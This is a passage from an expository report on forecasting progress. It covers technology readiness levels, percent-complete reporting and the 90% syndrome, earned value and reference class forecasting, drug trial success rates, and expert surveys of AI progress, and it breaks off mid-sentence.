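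Conrow asked experts to compare the maturity of every pair of levels, and fitted a curve to their answers. El-Khoury and Kenley give it as

$$\text{adjusted level} = 0.346 + 0.012 \times \text{level}^3.$$

The steps on this scale keep getting larger, and the largest is from level 8 to level 9. Level 6 becomes 2.9, about a third of the way up the scale.

Time, cost and expert opinion therefore give three different spacings between levels, and there is no reason to expect them to agree. The spacing also varies with the technology. In the development times that Fahimian and Behdinan used, an engine seal took six years to go from level 5 to level 6, longer than its four previous steps combined. A method for inspecting materials without damaging them took one year for the same step and one year for each of the three steps before it.

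*Technology Estimating* (Cole, Reeves and colleagues, 2013) reports that in 2011 NASA's cost specialists knew of no good method, supported by data, for estimating the cost of advancing a technology by one readiness level. Better records would help, because much of the necessary information was in technologists' heads, in storage or missing.

### Why averages and differences go wrong

The numbers on the scale show only an order, so averaging them is not meaningful. The letters A to I would carry the same information. Conrow (2011), in *Estimating Technology Readiness Level Coefficients*, argues that having only an order limits the scale's usefulness.

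Subtracting one readiness level from another isn't meaningful because equal differences can stand for very different amounts of work. Each column in this table covers two levels, and the times come from the NASA data.

| Technology | Level 2 to level 4 | Level 7 to level 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Particle imaging, which measures airflow | 6.5 years | 0.6 years |
| Supercritical wing | 2 years | 13 years |

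Averaging fails for the same reason. Suppose one system has components at levels 2 and 9, and another has two components at level 6. The averages are 5.5 and 6, so the second system looks more mature. On Conrow's adjusted scale the averages are 4.8 and 2.9, so the first looks more mature. The ranking depends on which numbers someone assigned to the levels, so the levels themselves do not support it.

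Weighting by cost, as Dubos and colleagues did, can also hide an immature component that delays the launch. Suppose 90% of a spacecraft's budget goes to components at level 8 and 10% to a single component at level 3. The weighted average is 7.5, which they would round down to 7, and programmes at level 7 slipped by an average of 19%. But if the spacecraft cannot fly without the level 3 component, the launch has to wait for it. The team argued that components with a small share of the budget are unlikely to affect the schedule critically, which will often be true but is not guaranteed.

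Many companies instead give a system the level of its lowest-rated component. This respects the order of the levels, but it can be too pessimistic. An engineering manager at BP described a blowout preventer, a safety device for oil wells, that fell to level 3 because nobody had tested its new valves under the sea. A quick test in a pressure chamber would have brought the valves to level 5.

Dubos and Saleh later modelled a spacecraft as a portfolio of technologies, including both the maturity of its instruments and the spread of readiness levels among them. El-Khoury and Kenley suggest treating each level as a separate category in a regression. This amounts to estimating a base rate for each level, and it requires no assumption about the distances between levels. It requires enough programmes at each level, but the NASA sample had about six.

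### Complaints from engineers

Olechowski and colleagues interviewed staff at NASA, Raytheon, BP, Bombardier, John Deere, Alstom and Google, and identified 15 problems with using the scale. They sorted these into three groups: system complexity, planning and review, and validity of the ratings.

Several complaints about complexity arise because engineers rate components separately, while many failures occur where components meet. An Alstom engineer said that a technology isn't ready unless it integrates with what surrounds it. NASA's handbook implies that putting one immature new part in a proven vehicle lowers the readiness level of the whole vehicle, but the agency's staff still treated this as an open question.

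Organisations also disagree on which components to rate. Oil companies may rate every nut and bolt, at great expense. Raytheon rates only the critical technologies and has to revise its list whenever the design changes. Once the components are rated, managers have hundreds of ratings and little guidance on which to act on first.

The common planning problem is that a project reaches a review with a technology below the required level. Managers can cancel, wait or grant a waiver, but most of the organisations had no formal procedure for waivers. BP's procedure required 15 signatures. Few organisations linked a low level to a decision about a back-up technology. At Google, new products could follow each other within 12 months, but their technologies took two or three years, so staff had to guess whether a technology would be ready for the next product.

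The complaints about validity matter most for forecasting. Reviewers can disagree about what words such as "demonstration" and "validation" require. At Bombardier, one reviewer might insist on a physical test where another would accept a simulation. The person who knows a technology best may also be its advocate, and a manager at John Deere said that whoever favours a technology inevitably rates it higher than everyone else. A base rate accounts for this bias only if the bias stays constant.

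### Rating the next step separately

Two of the 15 problems concern the future directly. A technology's readiness level does not show how much effort it will take to reach the next level, or how likely the technology is to reach it. Development can be long and expensive for a technology at level 6 and easy for one at level 2.

The proposed fix is to add a second rating, for difficulty. John Mankins, who wrote NASA's 1995 description of the levels, proposed a "research and development degree of difficulty" in 1998. James Bilbro, a consultant to NASA, developed a similar "advancement degree of difficulty". Olechowski and colleagues found that neither was popular in industry, although BP had rated more than 500 components on one project by both level and difficulty.

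A separate difficulty rating would distinguish the two technologies in the example, which the readiness level cannot do. But the rating is a forecast, and the people who make it can be as optimistic about difficulty as they are about schedules. A rating of "medium difficulty" is also harder to check afterwards than an estimate of a 60% chance of reaching level 7 by a given date.

Alstom came closest to a direct probability estimate and was the only organisation in the interviews to use a likelihood of progress. Its innovation team used a technology's readiness level as one of several inputs to a "probability of technical success", which it plotted against the technology's expected commercial value. After enough projects, the company could check whether these probabilities were well calibrated.

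### Readiness levels for AI

Spacecraft engineers usually know what a component has to do, whereas many AI systems can do many tasks with varying success. In *Futures of Artificial Intelligence through Technology Readiness Levels*, Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo (2021) therefore plotted readiness against generality, the range of tasks a technology can do. They found that narrow technologies could reach high readiness levels, while more general versions remained at lower ones.

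Their charts discourage the common mistake of assuming that a general version of a technology must be close because a narrow product is in everyday use. The positions on the charts are out of date because they predate the current general-purpose models. The charts also don't show how fast a technology will advance. The suggested short-term and medium-term trends are based on the past timelines of several technologies, and such forecasts depend on whether that pace continues.

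*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2022) adapts the scale for teams that build and deploy machine-learning products. Each level ends in a review, and a team may have to return to an earlier level, for instance when it finds a problem with its data.

Reviews can send a team back to repeat a level, which conflicts with the assumption in most of the NASA and defence models that technologies move through the levels in one direction. If a level takes three months and half of all reviews send the team back to repeat it, the expected time is six months, and an unlucky team could need a year or more. The framework can show which checks a product has passed and which remain, but predicting its release date would also require a record of how often teams go back and how long the repeats take.

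In both adaptations, a level still applies only to a particular use. A coding model that thousands of companies rely on has reached level 9 as a programming assistant. That level doesn't provide a date or a probability for the Automated Coder milestone, which involves a different use.

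## Percent-complete reports and overrun forecasts in large projects

Project managers often report progress as a percentage, which requires someone to decide what counts as the whole job and which parts are done. Percentages still seem more precise than readiness levels, because each point is supposed to stand for the same amount of work. Percentage scores for AI depend on the same kinds of decisions.

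The best-known failure of these reports is the *90% syndrome*. *Overcoming the 90% Syndrome* (Ford and Sterman, 2003) describes it as a pattern in which a project reaches about 90% completion on schedule, then stalls, and ends up taking about twice as long as planned. Ford and Sterman studied two chip projects, which they call Python and Rattlesnake, at a semiconductor company. The fourth column below shows when each project would have finished if it had continued at its average pace from before the deadline.

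| Project | Planned duration | Done by the deadline | Finish at the same pace | Actual finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 39 weeks | 73% | Week 53 | Week 69 |
| Rattlesnake | 34 weeks | 79% | Week 43 | Week 81 |

Both projects slowed sharply after their deadlines, though neither had reached 90% by then. Python's pace halved, from 1.8% to 0.9% a week. Rattlesnake had the higher percentage at its deadline but needed another 47 weeks, compared with 30 for Python.

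### Why progress stalls

*Understanding the "90% Syndrome" in Software Project Management* (Abdel-Hamid, 1988) simulates a NASA software project and traces the syndrome to two causes that act together. The team underestimates the job, and it can't measure progress well because unfinished software is hard to inspect. Suppose a team expects a program to take 100 days of work, but it will take 200. If the team judges progress by time spent, it will report the program as 90% complete after 90 days, when it is only 45% complete.

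Ford and Sterman's model adds rework. Each piece of work goes through a quality check and counts as finished if it passes. The check misses some errors, which a later phase may discover. The people who did the work must then fix it, check it and release it again. For example, a short circuit found in a prototype chip means a new design, a new layout, new masks and another prototype.

Flawed work counts towards the percentage complete until someone finds the error. In the model's standard case, staff do 55% more work than the project's nominal scope because of rework. Python's plan had allowed for no repeats between phases.

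Managers can make this worse by overlapping the phases to save time. In the simulation, 50% more overlap shortened the project by 22%, but the share of work that reached the customer with errors rose from 5% to 6.7%. Staff had to build on unfinished specifications and had less chance of catching mistakes early.

Some staff also hide errors they know about. *The Liar's Club* (Ford and Sterman, 2003) describes a defence contractor where people called the weekly meeting of team leaders "the liars' club". Each leader hid delays and hoped that someone else would admit to one first. The schedule would then slip for everyone, and the others could catch up without taking the blame.

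Ford and Sterman simulated the Python project with and without concealed rework. When teams in the early phases hid all the rework they discovered, the project looked faster for most of the original schedule but finished in week 77, compared with week 62 without concealment. Concealment raised total work from 134% to 200% of the project's scope, and the reported percentage complete fell for about ten weeks as testing exposed the errors.

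The plan was 39 weeks, so honest reporting would have removed less than half of the simulated delay. These figures come from a model that was fitted to one project and built on the assumption that staff normally hid half the rework they found. They show that rework and concealment can produce the syndrome, but not how much each contributes in other projects.

### Forecasting the final cost from progress so far

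*Earned value management* tries to make percentages more useful by comparing them with spending. It uses three amounts of money. *Planned value* is the budget for the work that should be done by now, *earned value* is the budget for the work that is actually done, and *actual cost* is what the work has cost. The *cost performance index* is

$$\text{CPI} = \frac{\text{earned value}}{\text{actual cost}}.$$

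An index of 0.8 means that each dollar spent has bought 80 cents' worth of budgeted work. If the remaining work is equally expensive, the final cost will be

$$\text{actual cost} + \frac{\text{budget} - \text{earned value}}{\text{CPI}} = \frac{\text{budget}}{\text{CPI}}.$$

A hypothetical software project has a budget of $10 million, spread evenly over 20 months. After 10 months, planned value is $5 million. The team has spent $5 million but reports that only 40% of the work is done, so earned value is $4 million. Dividing earned value by spending gives an index of 0.8, and dividing the budget by that index gives a forecast cost of $12.5 million. If spending continues at $0.5 million a month, the project will finish in month 25.

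Now suppose that a quarter of the work reported as finished contains errors nobody has found, and that fixing it costs as much as doing it the first time. The project has then earned only $3 million. If later work has errors at the same rate, the project will cost a third more than the forecast.

| | As reported | With hidden rework counted |
|---|---|---|
| Earned value at month 10 | $4 million | $3 million |
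| Cost performance index | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Forecast final cost | $12.5 million | $16.7 million |
| Forecast finish | Month 25 | Month 33 |
| Left to spend when the report reaches 90% | $1.25 million | $5.4 million |

In general, if a fraction *h* of the reported work is flawed, the correct forecast is the reported one divided by $1-h$. The last row shows how this produces the 90% syndrome. When the team reports 90%, it expects to need another two and a half months, but it needs almost eleven.

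### Does the index settle down early?

Many project managers trust the index once a project is about 20% complete. This rule comes from studies of US defence contracts by David Christensen and colleagues in the early 1990s, which found that the cumulative index seldom moved by more than 0.1 after that point. Henderson and Zwikael (2008) found that in smaller projects in Britain, Israel and Australia, the index often settled only after 80% completion.

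Even the stability found in the defence contracts leaves a fairly wide range of possible final costs. In the software example, a move of 0.1 either way from 0.8 would put the final cost between $11.1 million and $14.3 million. A stable index can also give a wrong forecast. If testing reveals the hidden errors only at the end, the example's index stays at 0.8 for 25 months, and the forecast is $4.2 million too low throughout.

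A better test is whether the index predicts the outcome. *Improving Project Estimates at Completion through Progress-Based Performance Factors* (Ottaviani, De Marco and colleagues, 2024) tested 71 versions of the forecast on 65 real construction projects. One simple version ignores the index and assumes that all remaining work will cost what was planned. In the software example, this version adds $6 million for the remaining work to the $5 million already spent, for a forecast of $11 million.

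Forecasts that assumed the remaining work would go to plan had an average error of 6.4% of the budget, compared with 7.9% for forecasts based on the standard index. The difference was larger for time, where forecasts that assumed the rest would go to plan were off by 11.8% of the planned duration and those that extrapolated the pace so far were off by 24.2%.

These results depend on the sample. Nearly half of the 65 projects finished within 5% of their budgets, so it was usually safe to assume that an early overspend would not continue. The same assumption would have led to poor forecasts for the chip projects.

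Ottaviani and colleagues also tested forecasts that start from the plan and give the index more weight as work proceeds. The version they ranked first for cost raises the index to the power of the fraction complete. In the software example, $0.8^{0.4}$ is about 0.91, which gives a forecast of $11.6 million. This version's average error was 6.2%, hardly better than 6.4%, and some of its lead may be due to luck because it was the best of 71 methods.

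The cost index did become more useful as projects progressed. Until projects were 65% complete, the versions with the smallest average cost errors still relied partly on the plan. Between 70% and 90%, the best version was a weighted average that gave 80% of the weight to the cost index and 20% to a similar index for the schedule. At 95%, when there was little left to predict, the cost index alone did best, with an average error of 1.7%.

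### People's own estimates

People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the *planning fallacy* in 1979. A manager who ignores the index and asks the people doing the work when they will finish will therefore probably get a date that is too early.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked psychology students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. Only about 30% finished by their predicted date. Even their average prediction for how long it would take if everything went as badly as possible, 48.6 days, was too short.

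Kahneman and Tversky argued that people underestimate how long a task will take because they adopt an "inside view", thinking through the steps of the task and neglecting how long similar tasks have taken. One manager told Ford and Sterman that his company's products took an average of 225% of their projected time, with a standard deviation of 85%. The company therefore had the information it needed to correct its plans. Based on that record, a product planned for 40 weeks would take about 90 on average.

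Researchers disagree about how much bias contributes to overruns in large projects. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 61 articles on the subject. It reports that Peter Love and colleagues blame complexity, uncertainty and ordinary forecasting error more than optimism, and that estimators are sometimes too pessimistic.

Forecasters can improve new estimates by correcting for past overruns without settling this dispute, as long as projects keep overrunning by about the same amount.

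### Starting from similar projects

*Reference class forecasting* applies such a correction. Kahneman and Tversky proposed the idea, and the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg turned it into a method for public works. The UK introduced it for transport projects in 2004. The American Planning Association endorsed it in 2005, as Flyvbjerg recounts in *From Nobel Prize to project management*.

*Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts* (Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam, 2020) describes how the method works. The forecaster finds similar finished projects, calculates how far each one missed its estimate, and arranges the misses into a distribution. The manager then decides what chance of an overrun is acceptable and raises the new project's estimate by the corresponding amount.

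The UK government's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) provides distributions for this purpose. The table shows how far projects exceeded the cost estimates in their full business cases. These estimates exclude any allowance for risk.

| Project type | Projects | Average overrun | Median overrun | Overrun exceeded by one project in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
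| Rail | 355 | 30% | 19% | 60% |
| Roads | 977 | 22% | 16% | 47% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 117 | 28% | 20% | 62% |
| Buildings | 149 | 44% | 13% | 84% |
| IT | 5,303 | 42% | 0% | 50% |

A railway estimated to cost £100 million would therefore have about a 50% chance of costing more than £119 million and a 20% chance of costing more than £160 million. These are direct probability estimates, but they come from a base rate rather than the planner's feeling about the railway.

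Applying a single correction to every budget can mislead. The median IT project finished on budget, but the average overrun was 42% because some projects ran far over. Adding 42% to every IT budget would give most projects far too much money and still leave the worst ones short.

The report also compares estimates from successive stages of approval. Reaching a later stage mostly rules out extreme overruns, but a typical project remains about as likely to exceed its budget by a moderate amount.

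Choosing the reference class takes judgment. A narrower class contains projects more like the one being forecast, but fewer of them. Oxford Global Projects, which advises the UK government, considers 20 to 30 similar projects enough. It also holds Flyvbjerg's database, so it has an interest in the method's success.

Servranckx and colleagues tested the trade-off on 52 real projects. In their preliminary results, grouping projects by one shared property, such as industry or size, improved time forecasts by an average of 2.2 percentage points. Grouping by five properties improved them by 6.9 points, and adding a sixth reduced the gain slightly. Across all the groupings, the average gain was 4.3 points for time and 2.6 for cost.

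When the researchers' correction also allowed for the spread of past errors, forecasts were on average 6.4 points worse than the original estimates for time and 4.1 points worse for cost. They suspect this made the forecasts too pessimistic. A budget with a safety margin is meant to exceed the most likely cost, so managers should keep it separate from their best guess.

Publishing a larger budget may also change what the project costs. Abdel-Hamid (1990) argues in *On the Utility of Historical Project Statistics for Cost and Schedule Estimation* that a project's final cost depends partly on its first estimate. If a team given 30% more money finds ways to spend it, the new forecast will look accurate even though the same team might have finished for less.

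Promoters sometimes deliberately understate costs to get a project approved. Flyvbjerg thinks the method has less potential where this is the main problem. Kahneman was more hopeful, because the method relies on past results instead of the promoter's account of the project.

### Which method works best, and when

Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, compared reference class forecasting with earned value and Monte Carlo simulation. Reference class forecasting did best for both cost and time. The most accurate cost forecasts came from the narrowest class, which contained projects from the same company.

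It is unclear how strong this evidence is. The UK government describes the study as covering 56 construction projects, whereas Cantarelli and colleagues describe a test on a single project. Both descriptions could be right if most of the 56 projects were used only to form the reference classes. The comparison also favored stable forecasts, and a reference class forecast made before the project starts stays the same because nobody updates it.

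In an earlier study of 51 real projects, *Empirical Evaluation of Earned Value Management Forecasting Accuracy for Time and Cost* (2015), Batselier and Vanhoucke concluded that earned value can give highly accurate forecasts. This is compatible with their later result, since earned value can be accurate without being the most accurate method available.

The advantage of reference classes is clearest early on, when a project has little record of its own. Cantarelli and colleagues cite Bayram and Al-Jibouri's study of 420 Turkish building projects, in which reference classes gave the most accurate cost forecasts in the early stages. After the design stage, statistical models such as simple linear regression did better.

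Reference class forecasting does not always improve on other methods, even at the start of a project. Fridgeirsson found no clear reason to adopt it for Icelandic transport projects, where existing forecasts were already fairly accurate. In Saudi Arabia, a model that predicted overruns from their causes in similar past projects beat both reference class forecasting and a fixed 10% allowance.

People can also use past projects without a large database. In *Relative performance of judgmental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, 55 people with some expertise judged whether projects would meet their objectives. They were more accurate when they used comparable projects than when they used unaided judgment, and more accurate still when they pooled their comparisons in groups.

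Once work is under way, forecasts are best when they combine a reference class with the project's own record. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2017), in *Improving project forecast accuracy by integrating earned value management with exponential smoothing*, gave recent performance more weight than older performance and used similar past projects to decide how much more. On 23 real projects, this reduced the average percentage error by 13.9% for time and about 22% for cost, compared with the best standard earned value methods. If the standard method missed the final cost by 10% on average, the combined method would miss it by about 7.8%.

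Near the end of a project, its own figures contain most of the useful information, provided that the work reported as done is actually done. That is easier to check on a construction site, the source of most of this evidence, than in a chip or a program whose errors appear only in testing. Rattlesnake was reported as 79% complete when it had used only 42% of the time it would eventually take.

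## Trial phases and expert forecasts in drug development

Thousands of drugs have gone through the same trial phases, and public records show what happened to most of those drugs. Researchers have also asked doctors to estimate the chances that particular trials would succeed, so drug development allows a fairly direct comparison between stages and expert judgment.

A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials in people. Phase 1 tests safety, usually in a small group. Phase 2 tests whether the drug works against a particular disease. Phase 3 tests the drug in more patients and against other treatments. The company then asks a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), to approve it.

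### From Phase 1 to approval

Citeline, a pharmaceutical data company, calculated success rates from 10,954 development programmes between 2014 and 2023. A programme is one drug for one disease, so a drug tested against three diseases counts three times. The last two columns are calculated from the first.

| Stage | Chance of passing it | Chance of approval on entering it | Programmes entering it, per 1,000 in Phase 1 |
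|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 47.3% | 6.7% | 1,000 |
| Phase 2 | 28.0% | 14.1% | 473 |
| Phase 3 | 55.0% | 50.5% | 132 |
| Regulator's review | 91.8% | 91.8% | 73 |

For a drug entering Phase 1, the chance of approval is the product of the four rates:

$$0.473 \times 0.280 \times 0.550 \times 0.918 \approx 0.067.$$

About 67 of the 1,000 programmes would therefore end in approval. Passing Phase 1 raises the chance of approval by only 7 percentage points, while passing Phase 2 raises it by 36. Someone who gave a drug entering Phase 2 a 25% chance because it had completed one of four steps would be estimating almost twice the historical rate.

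The phase success rates can be multiplied even if the phases aren't independent, because each rate covers only the drugs that reached that phase. But the rates must stay the same while the drug is in trials. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) puts the median time in trials at 5.9 to 7.2 years for most diseases and 13.1 years for cancer. A cancer drug that enters Phase 1 today will probably be in Phase 3 in the late 2030s, when the success rate may have changed.

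Wong and colleagues used 406,038 trial records from 2000 to 2015 and concluded that 13.8% of programmes entering Phase 1 reach approval, about twice Citeline's figure. Much of the gap comes from how they counted. If a drug had trial records for Phase 1 and Phase 3 but not Phase 2, they assumed that it had passed Phase 2 and that the record was missing. They got 6.9% from the same database when they multiplied only the transitions they could observe, and 21.6% when they kept the first method but counted only each drug's lead disease.

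A forecaster who uses one of these rates needs to know what it measures. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, also criticise multiplying phase rates, and compare the number of drugs entering Phase 1 with the number approved.

### How much the disease matters

The next table uses the transitions that Wong and colleagues observed between 2005 and 2015. Its Phase 3 column includes the regulator's review. (In a *Corrigendum* (2018), they corrected some other transition rates, which a spreadsheet formatting problem had garbled.)

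| Disease area | Phase 1 to 2 | Phase 2 to 3 | Phase 3 to approval | Phase 1 to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 29.7% | 20.3% | 35.5% | 2.1% |
| Central nervous system | 40.7% | 30.2% | 51.1% | 6.3% |
| Cardiovascular | 39.9% | 38.2% | 62.2% | 9.5% |
| Vaccines for infectious diseases | 40.8% | 32.6% | 85.4% | 11.4% |
| Eye diseases | 51.9% | 34.7% | 74.9% | 13.5% |
| All areas | 35.2% | 27.4% | 59.0% | 5.7% |

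A vaccine entering Phase 1 was more than five times as likely to reach approval as a cancer drug. With the method that fills in missing trials, the chances are 33.4% for vaccines and 3.4% for cancer drugs, nearly a tenfold difference. For 2014–2023, MedPath's *Biopharma Clinical Success Rates Drop to 6.7% Amid Evolving R&D Landscape* still shows differences between disease areas, with rates of 19.1% for blood diseases and 4.5% for respiratory diseases.

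Success rates also vary within a disease area. Some cancer trials select patients by a biomarker, a measurable trait such as a genetic mutation that suggests the drug will work for them. Cancer programmes that selected patients this way had a 10.7% chance of going from Phase 1 to approval, compared with 1.6% for the rest. Selection may not explain the whole gap, because companies may have used biomarkers mainly for drugs they already understood well. Whatever causes the gap, forecasters can use it to estimate a programme's chance of approval.

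Accounting for disease area improves forecasts of drug approval. Giving every programme in Phase 3 the overall 59% chance of approval would have produced a Brier score of 0.242 (lower is better), compared with about 0.220 for giving each programme the rate for its own disease area. That is a real gain in resolution, but most of the uncertainty remains.

### Oncologists who forecast other people's trials

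Funders and ethics committees already rely on experts to judge individual treatments. In *Ethical considerations before launching a clinical cancer trial*, a researcher who has tested such judgments told The ASCO Post that trials involve a lot of expert judgment, partly because patients and resources are scarce.

In the 2021 study discussed in that interview, Benjamin and colleagues recruited 137 oncologists who specialised in lung, colorectal or genitourinary cancer. Each estimated the chances of five ongoing randomised trials in their own specialty achieving their main goals.

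| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Base rates | 0.19 |
| 50% for every trial | 0.25 |
| Oncologists' forecasts, combined | 0.25 |
| Individual oncologists, on average | 0.29 |
| Random numbers | 0.33 |

The oncologists' average forecast was 34%, below the 40% of trials that succeeded, but they couldn't tell which trials would succeed. If we pick one successful trial and one unsuccessful trial at random, a forecaster with no insight gives the successful one the higher chance half the time. The individual oncologists did so 52% of the time, and their combined forecasts did so 43% of the time.

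The oncologists had the opposite problem from the overconfident expert in the example of 100 projects, who could separate weak projects from strong ones but gave numbers that were too high. Adding or subtracting a few points would hardly have helped the oncologists. They lost accuracy by giving different trials different chances when those differences were unrelated to the outcomes. If they had all given 34% for every trial, they would have scored about 0.24.

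Any constant forecast would have scored at least 0.24, so the base-rate score of 0.19 suggests that the algorithm gave different rates to different kinds of trial. Its advantage may be partly luck, because the study covered few trials. The 95% confidence interval for the combined forecasts (0.16 to 0.36) includes the base-rate score.

### Investigators who forecast their own trials

In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) asked the leaders of 4,443 new trials to estimate the chances of three events: a statistically significant main result in favour of the treatment, full recruitment of patients, and completion by the planned date. They received 740 replies.

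| Event | Trials with a known outcome | Average forecast | How often it happened | Investigators' Brier score | Base-rate Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive main result | 104 | 60% | 43% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 79% | 43% | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Completion on time | 536 | 72% | 13% | 0.52 | 0.14 |

The investigators did no better than saying 50% every time on the main result, and much worse on the other two events. (The base-rate score for the main result is a calculation from the 48.3% base rate that the researchers used.)

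The 27% base rate for completion on time was itself a poor estimate, about twice the frequency in the sample. The researchers had calculated it from trials that finished by December 2019, which would leave out late trials that were still running. Yet it scored far better than the investigators, whose average forecast was off by almost 60 percentage points.

On the main result, however, the investigators' forecasts were informative, giving a successful trial a higher chance than an unsuccessful one about 76% of the time. Their calibration loss was 0.064, so correcting their optimism would have lowered their score to about 0.19, well below the 0.25 for the base rate. These investigators do resemble the overconfident expert with the 100 projects. The corrected score somewhat overstates their skill, because it assumes a correction fitted to the same 104 results.

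The same correction would not have made their forecasts of on-time completion useful, because the investigators could hardly tell which trials would run late. Removing the calibration loss of 0.406 leaves a score of about 0.11, almost the same as the score from forecasting 13% for every trial.

The two studies covered different trials, so comparing them does not show that running a trial gives people insight that other specialists lack. Only 12 of the 104 trials with a main result were about cancer, and the rest included trials of supplements, devices and behavioural treatments. Telling a promising trial from a weak one may be easier in such a mixed group than among five trials for the same kind of cancer. Only 17% of the investigators replied, so the results may not apply to those who did not.

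### Combining judgment with the record

Experts could instead use reference class forecasting, one version of which is the "human forest". According to a grant summary on Grantome, forecasters use a database of past trials to build a group of cases they consider comparable, and base their forecast on how often those cases succeeded. The name comes from the random forest, a statistical model that learns from past data how to divide cases into groups. Atanasov, Joseph and colleagues (2022) compared people using the human forest method with a random forest model in *Human Forest vs. Random Forest in Time-Sensitive COVID-19 Clinical Trial Prediction*.

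Covid-19 was hard for both methods because no trials for the disease had been completed when the pandemic began. Forecasters had to decide, for example, whether a trial had more in common with trials of other antiviral drugs or with other trials in very ill patients.

The choice of comparison group can change the estimate a lot. Suppose a forecaster wants the chance of approval for a Phase 3 cancer drug whose trials select patients by a biomarker. In the data from Wong and colleagues, the approval rate from Phase 3 is 59.0% for all programmes, 35.5% for cancer programmes and 63.6% for cancer programmes with biomarker selection. If the narrowest group is the right one, the rate for all cancer programmes is a worse estimate than the rate for all programmes.

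Drug companies often start from a base rate and adjust it. Hampson (2021) describes companies that subjectively adjust industry-wide success rates for each drug, and objects that this is opaque and wastes data from earlier trials. The alternative is a Bayesian calculation at the end of Phase 2, in which the trial data determine much of the adjustment.

A simplified calculation starts with Citeline's 55% success rate for Phase 3, which corresponds to odds of 55 to 45, or about 1.2 to 1. If a drug that will pass Phase 3 is twice as likely to produce the observed Phase 2 results as one that will fail, the odds double to about 2.4 to 1, a 71% chance of success. An expert can still disagree about the factor of two, but colleagues can see that assumption and check it against other drugs.

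### What gives a phase a usable base rate

The first requirement is enough comparable cases. If a fraction *q* of *n* past cases succeeded, the standard error of the base rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}.$$

The standard error of the success rate is 1.4 percentage points for the 1,236 cancer programmes in Phase 3 and 5.5 points for the 77 that used biomarkers to select patients. With six cases, roughly the number of NASA programmes at each readiness level, a rate near 50% has a standard error of 20 points.

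Outsiders also need to see the failures to estimate success rates accurately. Wong and colleagues note that organisations tended to report only their successful trials, especially before a 2007 US law required them to register trials publicly. Suppose 40 of 100 trials succeed and sponsors don't report half of the failures. The public record then shows 40 successes in 70 trials, an apparent success rate of 57% instead of 40%.

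Public results create a different problem when the forecaster is a language model, because its training data may include the outcome. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) audits language-model forecasts of whether Phase 3 cancer trials reach completion, with this problem in mind. A model that has memorized outcomes will appear to forecast past trials very well, but memorization won't help it forecast trials that are still running.

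Regulators help keep the stages comparable by requiring the same kinds of evidence from every company, and a company cannot approve its own drug. But a company can abandon a drug between phases for financial or strategic reasons. Wong and colleagues generally treat a programme as terminated if no Phase 2 trial has followed within 360 days of Phase 1, whatever the reason. The early rates therefore measure companies' willingness to continue as well as how well their drugs work.

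Finally, the rates have to be reasonably stable. *Need for NAMs* collected failure rates from 25 publications, covering drugs that entered trials from 1963 onwards. A follow-up, *Six decades of evidence*, puts clinical failure at between about 80% and 91% over the whole period. That range rules out a 50% chance of success for a typical new drug, but it still allows the success rate to vary by a factor of two.

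A drug's chance of going from Phase 1 to approval can more than halve within a decade. Wong and colleagues found that it fell from 11.2% in 2005 to 5.2% in 2013, before recovering. Using the 2005 rate in 2013 would have added only 0.0036 to the expected Brier score, but an investor with 1,000 programmes would have expected 112 approvals instead of 52. More recently, Citeline's figure fell from 7.9% to 6.7% in three years. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* reports a fall in each successive analysis. For vaccines, *Data-Driven Vaccine Clinical Trial Design Features and Associated Progress Patterns* found that the share of trials leading to a further stage fell between 2012 and 2017, then rose to a peak in 2021.

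AI developers publish many test results, but AI development lacks a large set of comparable cases, stable rates and, for the most part, outside gatekeepers. Few models have reached any given capability threshold, and the company that built a model usually decides whether the model has reached it.

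## Estimates of how far AI has come towards human level

Researchers can guess how much of the distance to human-level AI their field has covered, even though nobody has a plan that lists all the work, as a manager would for a chip project. A forecaster can turn the guess into a date by assuming that the pace will continue.

### Hanson's survey

Robin Hanson, an economist, worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993. In 2012, after a conference on probabilistic methods in AI, he guessed in *AI Progress Estimate* that this part of the field had covered 5–10% of the distance to human ability in 20 years. A few others at the conference with 20 years' experience roughly agreed. Until 2017, he asked about 15 experts he met at workshops and other events how much of that distance their own subfields had covered in 20 years.

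The last column of the table shows how long the field would take, from the year of the answer, to reach human level if it kept its average pace.

| Year | Expert | Field | Distance covered in 20 years | Change in pace | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Hanson and others | Probabilistic methods | 5–10% | None | 180–380 |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None | 380 |
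| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None | 180 |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Not stated | Over 1,980 |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | Not stated | 80 |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster | Over 1,980 |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early vision | 5% | Slower | 380 |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower | 180 |
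| 2015 | Margaret Boden | No particular field | 5% | Not stated | 380 |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster | 380 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster | 180 |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster | 380 |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | Not stated | Over 3,980 |

If a field covers a fraction *f* of the distance in *T* years, the whole journey takes

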